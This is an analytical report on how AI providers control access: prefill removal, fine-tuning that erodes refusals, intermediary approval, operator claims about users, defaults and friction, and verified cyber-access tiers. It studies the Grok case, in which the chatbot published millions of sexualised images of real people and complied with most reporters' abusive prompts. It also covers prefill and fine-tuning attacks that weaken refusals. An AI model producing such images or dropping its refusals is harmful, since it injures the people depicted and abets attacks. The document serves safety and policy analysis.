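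In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and 8 commercial ones. They found that letting users supply the start of an answer raised compliance with harmful requests 3.4-fold on average among the open models in their faster mode, but barely changed the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic had offered the feature for years but dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a request to that model returns an error if it supplies the opening of the reply. Developers who only wanted a fixed format can specify it directly. The others lost something, though probably not much. Removing an ability requires no identity checks, excludes no group of customers, and works equally well against liars and careless developers. But it is attractive only when honest customers have a good substitute, and they rarely have one for the ability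 to write instructions.

Removing it from one company's API also has no effect on open-weight models, because users run these on their own machines and can supply any text they like.

### Further training on the developer's own data

An operator may want a model to sort insurance claims by its own categories or write in its house style. Instructions can describe such a task, but a model often learns it better from a few hundred worked examples. Some providers therefore let developers train a model further through the API without giving them the weights. In May 2026 OpenAI's index of developer guides still listed one such method, in which the developer teaches the model a preference by comparing pairs of answers.

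Fine-tuning requires more trust from the provider than the other powers do, because it changes the model itself. The provider has to believe that the examples serve the stated purpose and that training on them will leave the earlier safety training intact. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton University showed that fine-tuning could weaken safety training even when the examples did serve their stated purpose. A small number of harmful examples, submitted through OpenAI's API, largely undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless training data also weakened them, though by less.

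Those results describe an old model and an old service. OpenAI already screened training data with automated moderation when it opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in August 2023. It later added safety tests of the finished model and blocked models that failed too many of them. The tests matter more than the screening, because screening for bad data would miss harmless data that happens to weaken refusals, while a test can catch the damage whatever caused it and whatever the developer intended. A test can still miss behaviour that its questions do not cover.

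OpenAI's current policies also forbid customers to use its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, on the grounds that this can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. OpenAI has an obvious commercial motive too. No technical barrier enforces the rule, so it mostly restrains customers who care about keeping their accounts.

### Intermediaries and the hidden end user

Intermediaries, such as model routers and gateways, often do not know what their customers are building, whereas an operator that builds a coding assistant knows what its product is for. Developers like intermediaries because they can use models from many companies through one account, with one bill, and switch to another model when one fails or becomes too expensive.

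The provider then has two companies between itself and the person typing. Suppose a router has 5,000 customers, and one of them runs an app with 20,000 users. When a fraudster among those users sends a request, the app receives the fraudster's login, the router receives the app's credentials, and the provider may receive only the router's. The provider can either block the router, which cuts off thousands of innocent businesses, or let the fraudster continue. Someone the provider has already banned can also return anonymously through the router.

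Contracts can pass duties down this chain. Databricks, for example, tells its customers they are responsible for implementing the safeguards that come with OpenAI's models. Information about the end user passes back up the chain only if someone arranges it.

OpenAI changed its rules on 21 October 2026. Under the new policy, any company whose platform or service lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models must obtain the company's review and approval beforehand. A further page, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), confirms that the requirement took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI named routers and gateways as examples. It also lists what an approved intermediary has to do:

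- apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards
- examine suspected misuse
- deal with the concerns that come up
- enforce the rules consistently across its own services

An application does not need approval solely because its own features use an OpenAI model. The coding assistant described earlier is therefore exempt, although the firm that sells it must still follow the rest of the usage policies. APIYI appears to need approval because it resells GPT-6 Astra.

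Many products fall between these two. A general chat app that offers models from ten companies has its own features, such as search and saved conversations, but many of its customers use it for more or less direct access to the models. Because of the word "solely", OpenAI could still decide that such an app needs approval for some other reason, so the developer can't be sure whether it does.

Under the rule, OpenAI reviews the intermediary but still trusts it to investigate customers that OpenAI may not be able to see. The intermediary earns money from each of those customers, so it has a reason to overlook misuse, and the threat of losing approval has to outweigh that incentive. By early December the rule had been in force for two weeks, which is too short a time to judge whether the threat is strong enough.

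### An app whose users are all nurses

Suppose a company builds an app for hospital staff on another developer's model and tells the model in its instructions that every user is a nurse. A user asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative for an elderly patient.

The model should answer as it would answer a nurse. The operator has the authority to say who its product is for, and a nurse's job fully explains the question. The answer is in standard drug references, so someone lying about being a nurse would gain little from it, while a real nurse who got a vague reply might make a worse decision about a patient.

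The operator's statement that users are nurses should not justify every other request. If a user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, nursing does not explain the question, and a hard rule applies whatever the operator has written. If a user says that they live alone, have had an unbearable month, and want to know how much of the sedative would kill a person, the model should respond to the distress first. It can do so without doubting the operator, because nurses can be suicidal too. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new passage on this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America, it explains how a model should use conversations and other evidence to understand what people intend.

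A model can do all this without knowing whether the operator told the truth. The provider could try to find out, but the claim might be false in several ways, and each calls for a different check:

- The operator may be lying. The provider could confirm that the company exists and that it sells to hospitals.
- The operator may believe the claim without having checked it, for instance because anyone can sign up. The provider could try to open an account itself, or ask to see how the operator verifies its users.
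- A nurse may have shared a login. Only the operator is well placed to notice this, perhaps by requiring the hospital's own staff login.

Many nursing regulators publish searchable registers, so an operator could check each user's name and registration number against them. But a fraudster can copy a real nurse's details from the same register. The provider could also monitor what users ask over time. Thousands of questions about wound care and drug rounds would support the claim that the users are nurses, while a stream of questions about buying sedatives without a prescription would count heavily against it.

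OpenAI's own access rules vary with the stakes. In November 2026 it opened healthcare versions of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence, to organisations using the API. According to Releasebot, these organisations don't need a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace. But OpenAI requires approval of both the organisation and its authorised users for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model. The looser rules apply to a nurse app, which seems right because most of what it reveals is already published.

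The truth of the claim can still affect whether the app is allowed. OpenAI forbids customers to build tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from an American law firm, observes that OpenAI's restriction, added in 2025, mirrored a revision Anthropic had announced that August. If every user really is a nurse, a licensed professional is arguably involved in every conversation, at least for advice that nurses are qualified to give. If the users are members of the public, the operator may be breaking the policy. OpenAI could close the account, but only after it found out who was using the app.

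### The cost of checking every claim

Operators and many developers would object that a provider cannot check every claim about users. A general-purpose API is valuable because developers can quickly build things the provider never thought of. The instructions for these products contain many claims about users, such as that they are teachers, are over 18, or have signed a confidentiality agreement with their employer. To check them all, a provider would need access to the records of every profession in every country. Small firms would wait longest for approval, and people in places without searchable registers might never get it. The provider would also collect a lot of personal information about people with ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

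OpenAI's history gives this objection some support. The company used to review applications one by one, and it stopped the month ChatGPT was released. The changelog doesn't give a reason, so we can't conclude that review had proved impossible. While it lasted, review was quick, and developers built businesses under it. But it covered far fewer products than OpenAI would have to review now, and a form about an application's purpose is much easier to assess than a claim about each of its users.

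The objection rules out checking everything, but it is weak against checking only a few things. In a hypothetical case, a provider has 100,000 operators and a proper review of each takes two hours. Reviewing all of them would take 200,000 hours, or about 111 people working full-time for a year. If only 2% of operators make a claim that would unlock something seriously dangerous, reviewing those would take 4,000 hours, which two or three people could manage in a year. Approval for Rosalind Research and approval for intermediaries are selective checks of this sort. Each applies to a small group of customers whose false claims could do unusual damage, and leaves the rest of the API open.

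Finding the 2% is difficult. Customers who want a specialist model have to ask for it by name, and a router's business is fairly easy to recognise. But the claim about nurses is one sentence in a block of free text that the operator can rewrite at any time, so it might change after the provider has reviewed it.

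## Default settings and ease of use

A provider that cannot check what its users say about themselves can still use defaults and friction to change how much effort a harmful act takes. Friction is the steps, cost or delay between wanting to do something and doing it. Unlike a ban, defaults and friction leave the option available.

Suppose a photo app can blur strangers' faces. If it blurs them until the user switches the feature off, blurring is the default. If switching it off means waiting a day or paying a fee, the company has added friction. If nobody can switch it off, the company has banned showing strangers' faces unblurred. The same measure can be friction for one person and a ban for another. An adult with a bank card can pay the fee in a minute, while a 13-year-old without one may have no way to pay.

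To ban something, a provider needs a model or filter that can recognise it, and the wording of a dual-use request often doesn't reveal enough for that. Adding friction to a feature doesn't require recognising misuse, because the friction applies to everyone who uses the feature. But like the credential check in the earlier invented example, it helps only if malicious users are less willing than honest ones to put up with the effort.

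### How far defaults change ordinary choices

Behavioural scientists usually study defaults by comparing opt-in schemes, which enrol only people who ask to join, with opt-out schemes, which enrol everyone who doesn't object. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets making this comparison, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. For yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points. If 40% of employees would opt in to a pension scheme, an average opt-out default would raise enrolment to about 67%.

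The default significantly increased uptake in 46 of the datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices, but *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that such characteristics explained only 6.7% of the variance. In four experiments on time pressure reported in that paper, the default had an advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. The 27-point figure therefore can't simply be applied to a new product.

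Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three ways a default can influence choices. Accepting it takes no effort (ease). People may read it as the designer's recommendation (endorsement). They may also treat it as something they already have and dislike giving it up (endowment). Defaults were more effective in studies where they worked through endorsement or endowment.

### Whether the findings carry over to people who intend harm

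The choices studied in the literature on defaults, such as joining a pension scheme or registering as an organ donor, harm nobody, and many of the people making them had probably never thought hard about them. A fraudster has thought about what they are doing, and if a phishing campaign might earn thousands of dollars, neither two extra clicks nor a default they can change in a settings menu will stop them.

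Other misuse takes much less thought. Someone may see a stranger's photo, have a cruel idea and act on it within seconds. Defaults mattered most under these conditions in the time-pressure experiments. Users could also take a default as an endorsement, since a company that puts an editing button on every picture gives them some reason to think that editing other people's pictures is acceptable.

This suggests that defaults and friction should reduce impulsive misuse the most and planned misuse the least. That prediction is untested, because the studies it draws on looked at harmless choices. A test would need a product that suddenly made one kind of abuse much easier for a very large number of people. Events on the social network X in the winter of 2025–26 came close to such a test, although there was no control group.

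### Four steps become one

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which at the time also owned X. The company is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok has its own account on X, and when a user mentions that account in a reply, Grok answers publicly in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, set out what a person previously had to do to make and spread a sexualised image of somebody real:

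1. Find a capable tool, typically a "nudifier" app or website, or a specially trained model.
2. Obtain a picture of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the new image in private.
4. Post the image somewhere public.

Each step took some effort, and the person could still change their mind before the fourth. On X the tool was part of the site, the picture was often already in the post, and Grok published the result itself, so a user could do all four steps by typing one sentence.

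Grok's replies on X were also public by default, and they usually appeared underneath somebody else's post. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, contrasts this with standalone chatbots, whose users have to share an image themselves if they want others to see it. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. Those figures cover questions and fact-checks as well as image requests. When the request was for an image, the person in the picture and that person's followers were likely to see the result.

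### From the edit button to the block

Grok could edit pictures on X well before the abuse became widespread. From December 2024, paying subscribers could tag it in a post and ask for an edit, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website. Deepfake Watch reports that the Midas Project, an AI oversight group, warned xAI that month that Grok was close to being a nudification tool. Journalists at The Quint, an Indian news site, later searched X for requests to undress people. The earliest recent request that had worked was from 17 December 2025, and requests increased on 27 December.

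On 29 December X introduced one-click editing of images that people had posted. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January. The account had posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts, so output rose about fourteenfold.

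X first responded by limiting Grok's image generation and editing to paying users on 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times). AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22% of the images in its data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* found that Grok's website would produce nudified images without a login or a bank card. Where the site asked for the user's age, ticking a box was enough.

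On 14 January X announced a block on using Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block applied to paying users too. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked altered photos of this kind worldwide, but blocked wholly generated images only where they were illegal.

The ban had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website. Entertainment Law Review, a law school journal, notes that the Associated Press could still make nonconsensual images with a free X account in California after the company announced its restrictions. Five months later, Wired reporters found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's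 *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then several governments had opened investigations, and a European Union ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026 (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Counting the images

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. It counted images as sexualised if they showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant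 to look sexual.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The Center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. It found 101 sexualised images (0.5%) that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. The sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture would widen that range.

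Other counts from the same weeks are similar. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images sexualised women, or about 200,000 a day. In Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour over one day, or 160,000 a day. The Center's total averages 273,000 a day, but its definition also includes men and children. Musk sued the Center over earlier research and has an appeal pending, so neither side is neutral about the other, but the separate counts are close enough that the Center is unlikely to have grossly exaggerated.

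The Center did not examine users' prompts or whether the people shown had consented. If an adult performer asked Grok to edit a photo of herself to show her in a bikini, the resulting image would count towards the 3 million. The figure measures how many sexualised images Grok published, and the number of people wronged must be smaller.

Fontana and colleagues tried to measure the abuse directly. Using ten accounts, they visited Grok's page of replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and received it from Grok. A human annotator read all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations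 with retrievable images.

The researchers used the wording of the request as a guide to consent because they could not ask the people in the pictures. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and excluding those leaves 1,469 conversations, or 2.94%. The wording is imperfect evidence, since a user could pose as the person in the photo, or a couple might share an account. The researchers used only one annotator to expose fewer people to disturbing images, but this adds some uncertainty because people disagree about which pictures are intimate.

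### Why 65% minus 3% means nothing

The two studies measured different things, so the 62-percentage-point difference between their results is not a measure of how much X's restrictions reduced abuse.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 December to 8 January | 19 February to 27 March |
| X's official rules | Image tools open to all users | Paying users only, with a block on revealing clothing |
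| Unit | One image | One conversation in which Grok made an image |
| Number examined | 20,000 | 50,041 |
| What counted | Any sexualised image of a person | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok met |
| Evidence on consent | None | Wording of the request |
| Who judged | AI-assisted classification | AI screening, then one person |
| Result | 65% | 2.94–3.05% |

An invented example shows how much the definitions can matter. Suppose that Grok made 1,000 images on one day in December, and 650 showed somebody in swimwear or underwear. Of those, 250 were made from users' photos of themselves, and another 200 showed people who did not exist. The Center's method would give 65%, while a stricter method that counted only intimate images of other real people would give 20%. If the stricter method gave 3% in March, the true fall would be 17 points, not the 62 points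 found by comparing that 3% with the Center's figure. Nobody knows the December figure on the stricter definition, because Fontana and colleagues began collecting after both restrictions were in place. They say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed level.

Percentages also don't show changes in volume. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In the later dataset, Grok generated an image in only 2.5% of conversations. Requests that Grok refused would count in the first figure but not the second, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people were making far fewer pictures on X by the spring, and 3% of a much smaller number could be a large improvement even if the percentage had never changed.

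AI Forensics offers a better comparison over time because it used the same category, people in "minimal attire", in both periods. That category made up about half of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January, and less than 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came after the limit to paying users and largely before X announced its block. A paywall would reduce the number of images, but it isn't clear why it would change the share showing people in minimal attire. Perhaps subscribers asked for such pictures less often, or the craze was fading as the outcry grew. AI Forensics thinks X had added some safeguards, which would mean the company was filtering requests before it said so.

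Users may also have adapted their requests. In the later data, requests to put someone in a bikini or other swimwear, which had defined the craze in December, made up only 5.2% of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Changes to other sexualised outfits appeared in 54.1%. This would fit a block that recognised bikinis but missed many equivalents, though that remains a guess without the same breakdown for December.

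### Ease, publicity and weak refusals

The fourteenfold rise in Grok's output is weaker evidence that ease of use drives misuse than it seems. Requests had begun rising before the edit button existed. Two days after the button arrived, Musk advertised the feature to a huge audience in his posts, and every picture Grok published in a thread advertised it again.

The published totals can be used to roughly separate the effect of the button from that of the publicity. The Center's count starts on 29 December and the New York Times's on 31 December, so the difference between them, between 120,000 and 220,000 images, should be the output of 29 and 30 December. Subtracting that from the 311,762 images of 22–30 December leaves the output of the week before the button. On these figures, daily output rose two- to ninefold when the button arrived, and a further four- to eightfold after Musk's posts.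 The calculation mixes two separate counts and includes harmless pictures, so I would not rely on the exact factors, but it suggests that the button alone would have led to far fewer images. The effect of the publicity also depended on the button, since people who saw Musk's picture could join in only because editing had become free and quick.

The accounts behind the images are better evidence that free access mattered. Verified accounts made only 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, so most came from people whom the later paywall would have stopped or charged. Some of them might have paid if X had charged from the start, but it seems unlikely that most would have, since subscribers had been able to request edits for a year without anything on this scale.

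Grok's own refusals were weak in both rounds of testing by Reuters. The agency's *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot after X had announced its restrictions. According to the security firm Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round, including 31 where the reporters had told it that the person in the photo was vulnerable or would feel humiliated. In the second round, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests every time.

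These reporters openly described an abusive purpose and often got the picture anyway, so Grok behaved like the permissive model in the earlier comparison with the thief and the shopkeeper. Its instructions may have contributed. Virginia, which sued Musk's companies in November 2026, alleges that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). More safety training or stricter instructions could have stopped many of these requests without changing the edit button.

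X puts more of the blame on users. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, the company described people "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough in its sample. These accounts could both be true, because X was answering allegations about child sexual abuse material and explicit images made with its Grok Imagine generator, while AI Forensics was describing everyday requests to Grok's public account. But X's explanation cannot account for most of the pictures posted in January, since typing "put her in a bikini" does not circumvent any safeguard.

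Michigan Public (2026), carrying an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis, though both companies' chatbots now refuse such requests. If weak refusals alone had caused the flood, those tools might have produced one too. CIR observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale", and credits their safeguards. But pictures made in private chats don't appear on public pages where researchers could count them, so these products may have been misused more than anyone outside the companies can see.

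### A comparison that could separate the causes

X could have learned much more about the button's effect by first launching one-click editing in a randomly chosen half of its national markets. Users in both groups would have seen Musk's posts, and the model would have refused or complied in the same way for both, so a difference in abusive images per 1,000 users would have measured the effect of the button. Choosing individual users at random would have worked less well, because people without the button would have seen pictures made by people who had it and might have copied them by typing a request.

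To measure the effect of refusals as well, X could have divided each group again and given half of the countries a version of Grok that declined to sexualise real people:

| | Grok's existing refusals | Stronger refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Typed requests only | A | B |
| One-click editing | C | D |

Comparing A with C would show the button's effect when refusals were weak, and comparing B with D would show its effect when they were strong. If C were far above A while D stayed close to B, ease of use would be dangerous mainly when the model was permissive. A company whose model had good refusals could then keep its product convenient. If D were also well above B, the product would need some friction even with better refusals.

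Nobody should launch a tool they expect to produce abuse in order to measure the abuse. But X could have measured the effect of restricting the tool by withdrawing the button or adding the paywall in randomly chosen countries a few days before the rest. It would have needed to count the same thing in every group, preferably using Fontana and colleagues' stricter definition. It would also have needed to include Grok's website and app, because otherwise users who moved from X to the website would appear to have stopped.

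### Who remained after the restrictions

If friction mainly deters impulsive users, those who remain should be more persistent. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, or 4.2% of those in their data who had asked for images. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%, an average of about 34 each.

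That fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because there is no comparable figure from before the paywall. CIR had already found prolific accounts in an hour of requests on 7 January, when the tool was free for anyone to use, so a small group may have made a large share of the images all along. The hundreds of people who appeared only once in the later data also show that the paywall did not limit abuse to the most determined users. Many had presumably subscribed for other reasons, so an abusive request cost them nothing extra.

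The Associated Press (2026) reported that X gave accountability as a reason for restricting image tools to paid accounts. CIR argues that billing information makes paying users easier to identify and makes it harder for them to return under a new name after a ban. X accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens the link to a real person, although CIR thinks even having to pay this way would deter casual abusers. But Virginia said in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". Whether it did more than that depends on whether X used the billing details to find and remove the people responsible.

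## Verified identity and tiers of access

A company that takes card payments learns who is paying, but not whether that person should have access to a dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic now check much more than a bank card before they relax their safeguards. Both offer access tiers, which are levels of capability or permissiveness open only to users who meet stated conditions. In 2022 Shevlane called such vetting a "procedural use control", as opposed to a limit built into the software. He suggested that a developer who didn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could leave medical text in the training data and refuse access to anyone who planned to use the model for that purpose.

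### Four separate checks

Suppose a penetration tester, someone whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, asks a model for help breaking into a bank's website. Before answering, the provider could check four things:

| Question | Typical evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Passport and live selfie | A real person with a real passport intends harm |
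| What organisation do they belong to? | Business registration, company email address | Criminals registered the company |
| Is the task authorised? | Written permission from the system's owner | Someone forged the permission, or the work goes beyond it |
| Is the account still in the right hands? | Hardware security key, approved device | The rightful owner misuses the account |

A request can pass three of these checks and still be criminal. The tester might have given their real name, work for a genuine firm and be using their own account, but the bank never hired them. Or the bank may have hired them, but a thief has since taken over the account.

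Authorisation is probably the hardest of the four to check. People rarely change their names or employers, so a provider can check those once. Permission to attack a system changes with every client, and the evidence is usually a private contract. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates vetting the user from vetting the use case. It adds that a provider needs to keep checking whether a user's queries match their stated purpose.

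### Matching the credential to the answer

The scheme that Wybitul proposes sorts the model's answers instead of the user's questions:

1. The provider and outside experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and choose a credential for each category.
2. When the model generates an answer, a classifier decides whether it belongs to one of those categories.
3. If it does, the system looks up whether the user holds the credential.
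4. The user receives either the answer or a refusal that names the missing credential. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the answer and review it before the user sees it.

In Wybitul's example from biology, anyone can read basic facts about pathogens, but gene-editing instructions require an identity check, and details of the proteins on a virus's surface require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs under $2 per user and mainly serves to deter people and leave a record for investigators. The certificate is stronger evidence because some authority has judged that its holder can handle dangerous material.

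An adversary who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts would still need the certificate to get the answers. But so would an immunology student with an ordinary question about antibodies, and few students have a certificate. Wybitul tries to set an upper limit on how many conversations such a requirement would affect. In a dataset of a million conversations with Claude, topics that matched a list of biology keywords made up 0.85%, so even a crude system that demanded verification for all of them would not affect more than 99% of conversations. The burden would be uneven, however, because a virologist might face the check every day while most other people never would. The dataset also covered only Claude's free and Pro plans, so it excludes laboratories that use the API.

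Wybitul argues that a provider can start by giving verified users answers it already refuses to give anyone, because legitimate users then gain an option and lose nothing. This is right about legitimate users, but the change can reduce safety because any malicious users who obtain the credential also get those answers, as in the million-request example.

For the sorting, Wybitul considered an output classifier, a single model with an isolated module for each sensitive subject, and separate models for different groups of users. Nobody had tested any of these for this purpose. He thought separate models were impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of them. OpenAI has since built something close to separate models for cybersecurity, where it needs only a few.

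### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a dual-use request, because an attacker could also use the flaws found. Individuals who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals, and a few organisations could use more permissive models by invitation.

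In April OpenAI announced that it would expand its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its main model, to refuse less security work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises "clear, objective criteria" and rejects the idea that the company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

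In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red added specially trained cyber models for people who test attacks. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and Red users need further approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that OpenAI limited it to a small number of customers because it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should help keep the model on target, but a dishonest researcher could still set a scope that includes systems they have no permission to test.

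Blue has become less useful as the models have improved. By late November, Blue users still got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI kept standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone without Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Other independent researchers get the same refusals from OpenAI's newest general models as the public does.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. Persona, an identity-checking company, may verify the business first, and OpenAI then checks its eligibility and suitability. Organisations with Red must use single sign-on, which sends every login through the employer's system. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from internet addresses on an approved list. Even then, the model behaves as it does for everyone else until an administrator switches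 on reduced refusals for particular users or projects.

### One security request at three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the levels looked like in May. A user asks for working code that demonstrates a publicly known flaw, and then asks the model to try it on a live system. OpenAI published two responses to each request:

| Access | Demonstrate the known flaw | Try it on a live system |
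|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, standard | A filter stops the chat, or the model declines and offers safer checks | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | The model writes the demonstration and a practice server to run it on | The model declines and offers to look for the flaw without exploiting it |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | The model builds the tool and confirms that it works on a test system |

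The general model refused the first request by default but answered it in full when the only change was that the user had been approved. The second request required a different model, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

In the published exchange, GPT-5.5-Cyber does not check whether the user has permission to attack the system they name. OpenAI had vetted users and their organisations beforehand and allowed them to test only systems they had permission to test, but it appears to have relied on the user's word that each task was authorised. An approved tester who named a stranger's website might well have received the same help, at least until OpenAI's monitoring detected it.

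OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how models in the August tiers responded to a request for a tool that would get past a computer's protection for stored login data. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under standard safeguards and under Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied. On OpenAI's internal set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

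Blue made almost no difference here because it removed the filters around the model but left the model's trained refusals in place. The requests were deliberately difficult, so the 2.0% does not show how Blue handles everyday defensive work. OpenAI also measured whether the models complied, not whether the resulting code worked. Still, most of the change in behaviour came from safety training, while the access tier determined who could reach the model with the weaker refusals.

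### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely, and wanted defenders to have a head start before attackers had something similar. The organisations included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the total at about 40, compared with the thousands OpenAI was planning to admit.

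In June Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the early version of that program as free and limited to the Opus and Sonnet models.

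In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security, a product that scans a company's own code, on Mythos 5. This let more customers benefit from the model without direct access to it, since they receive only a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they can receive only a patch or an alert. Restricting access in this way is a good substitute for some identity checks, because customers who cannot write prompts cannot ask for an attack. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so someone still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

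On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the page for applicants, gives the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
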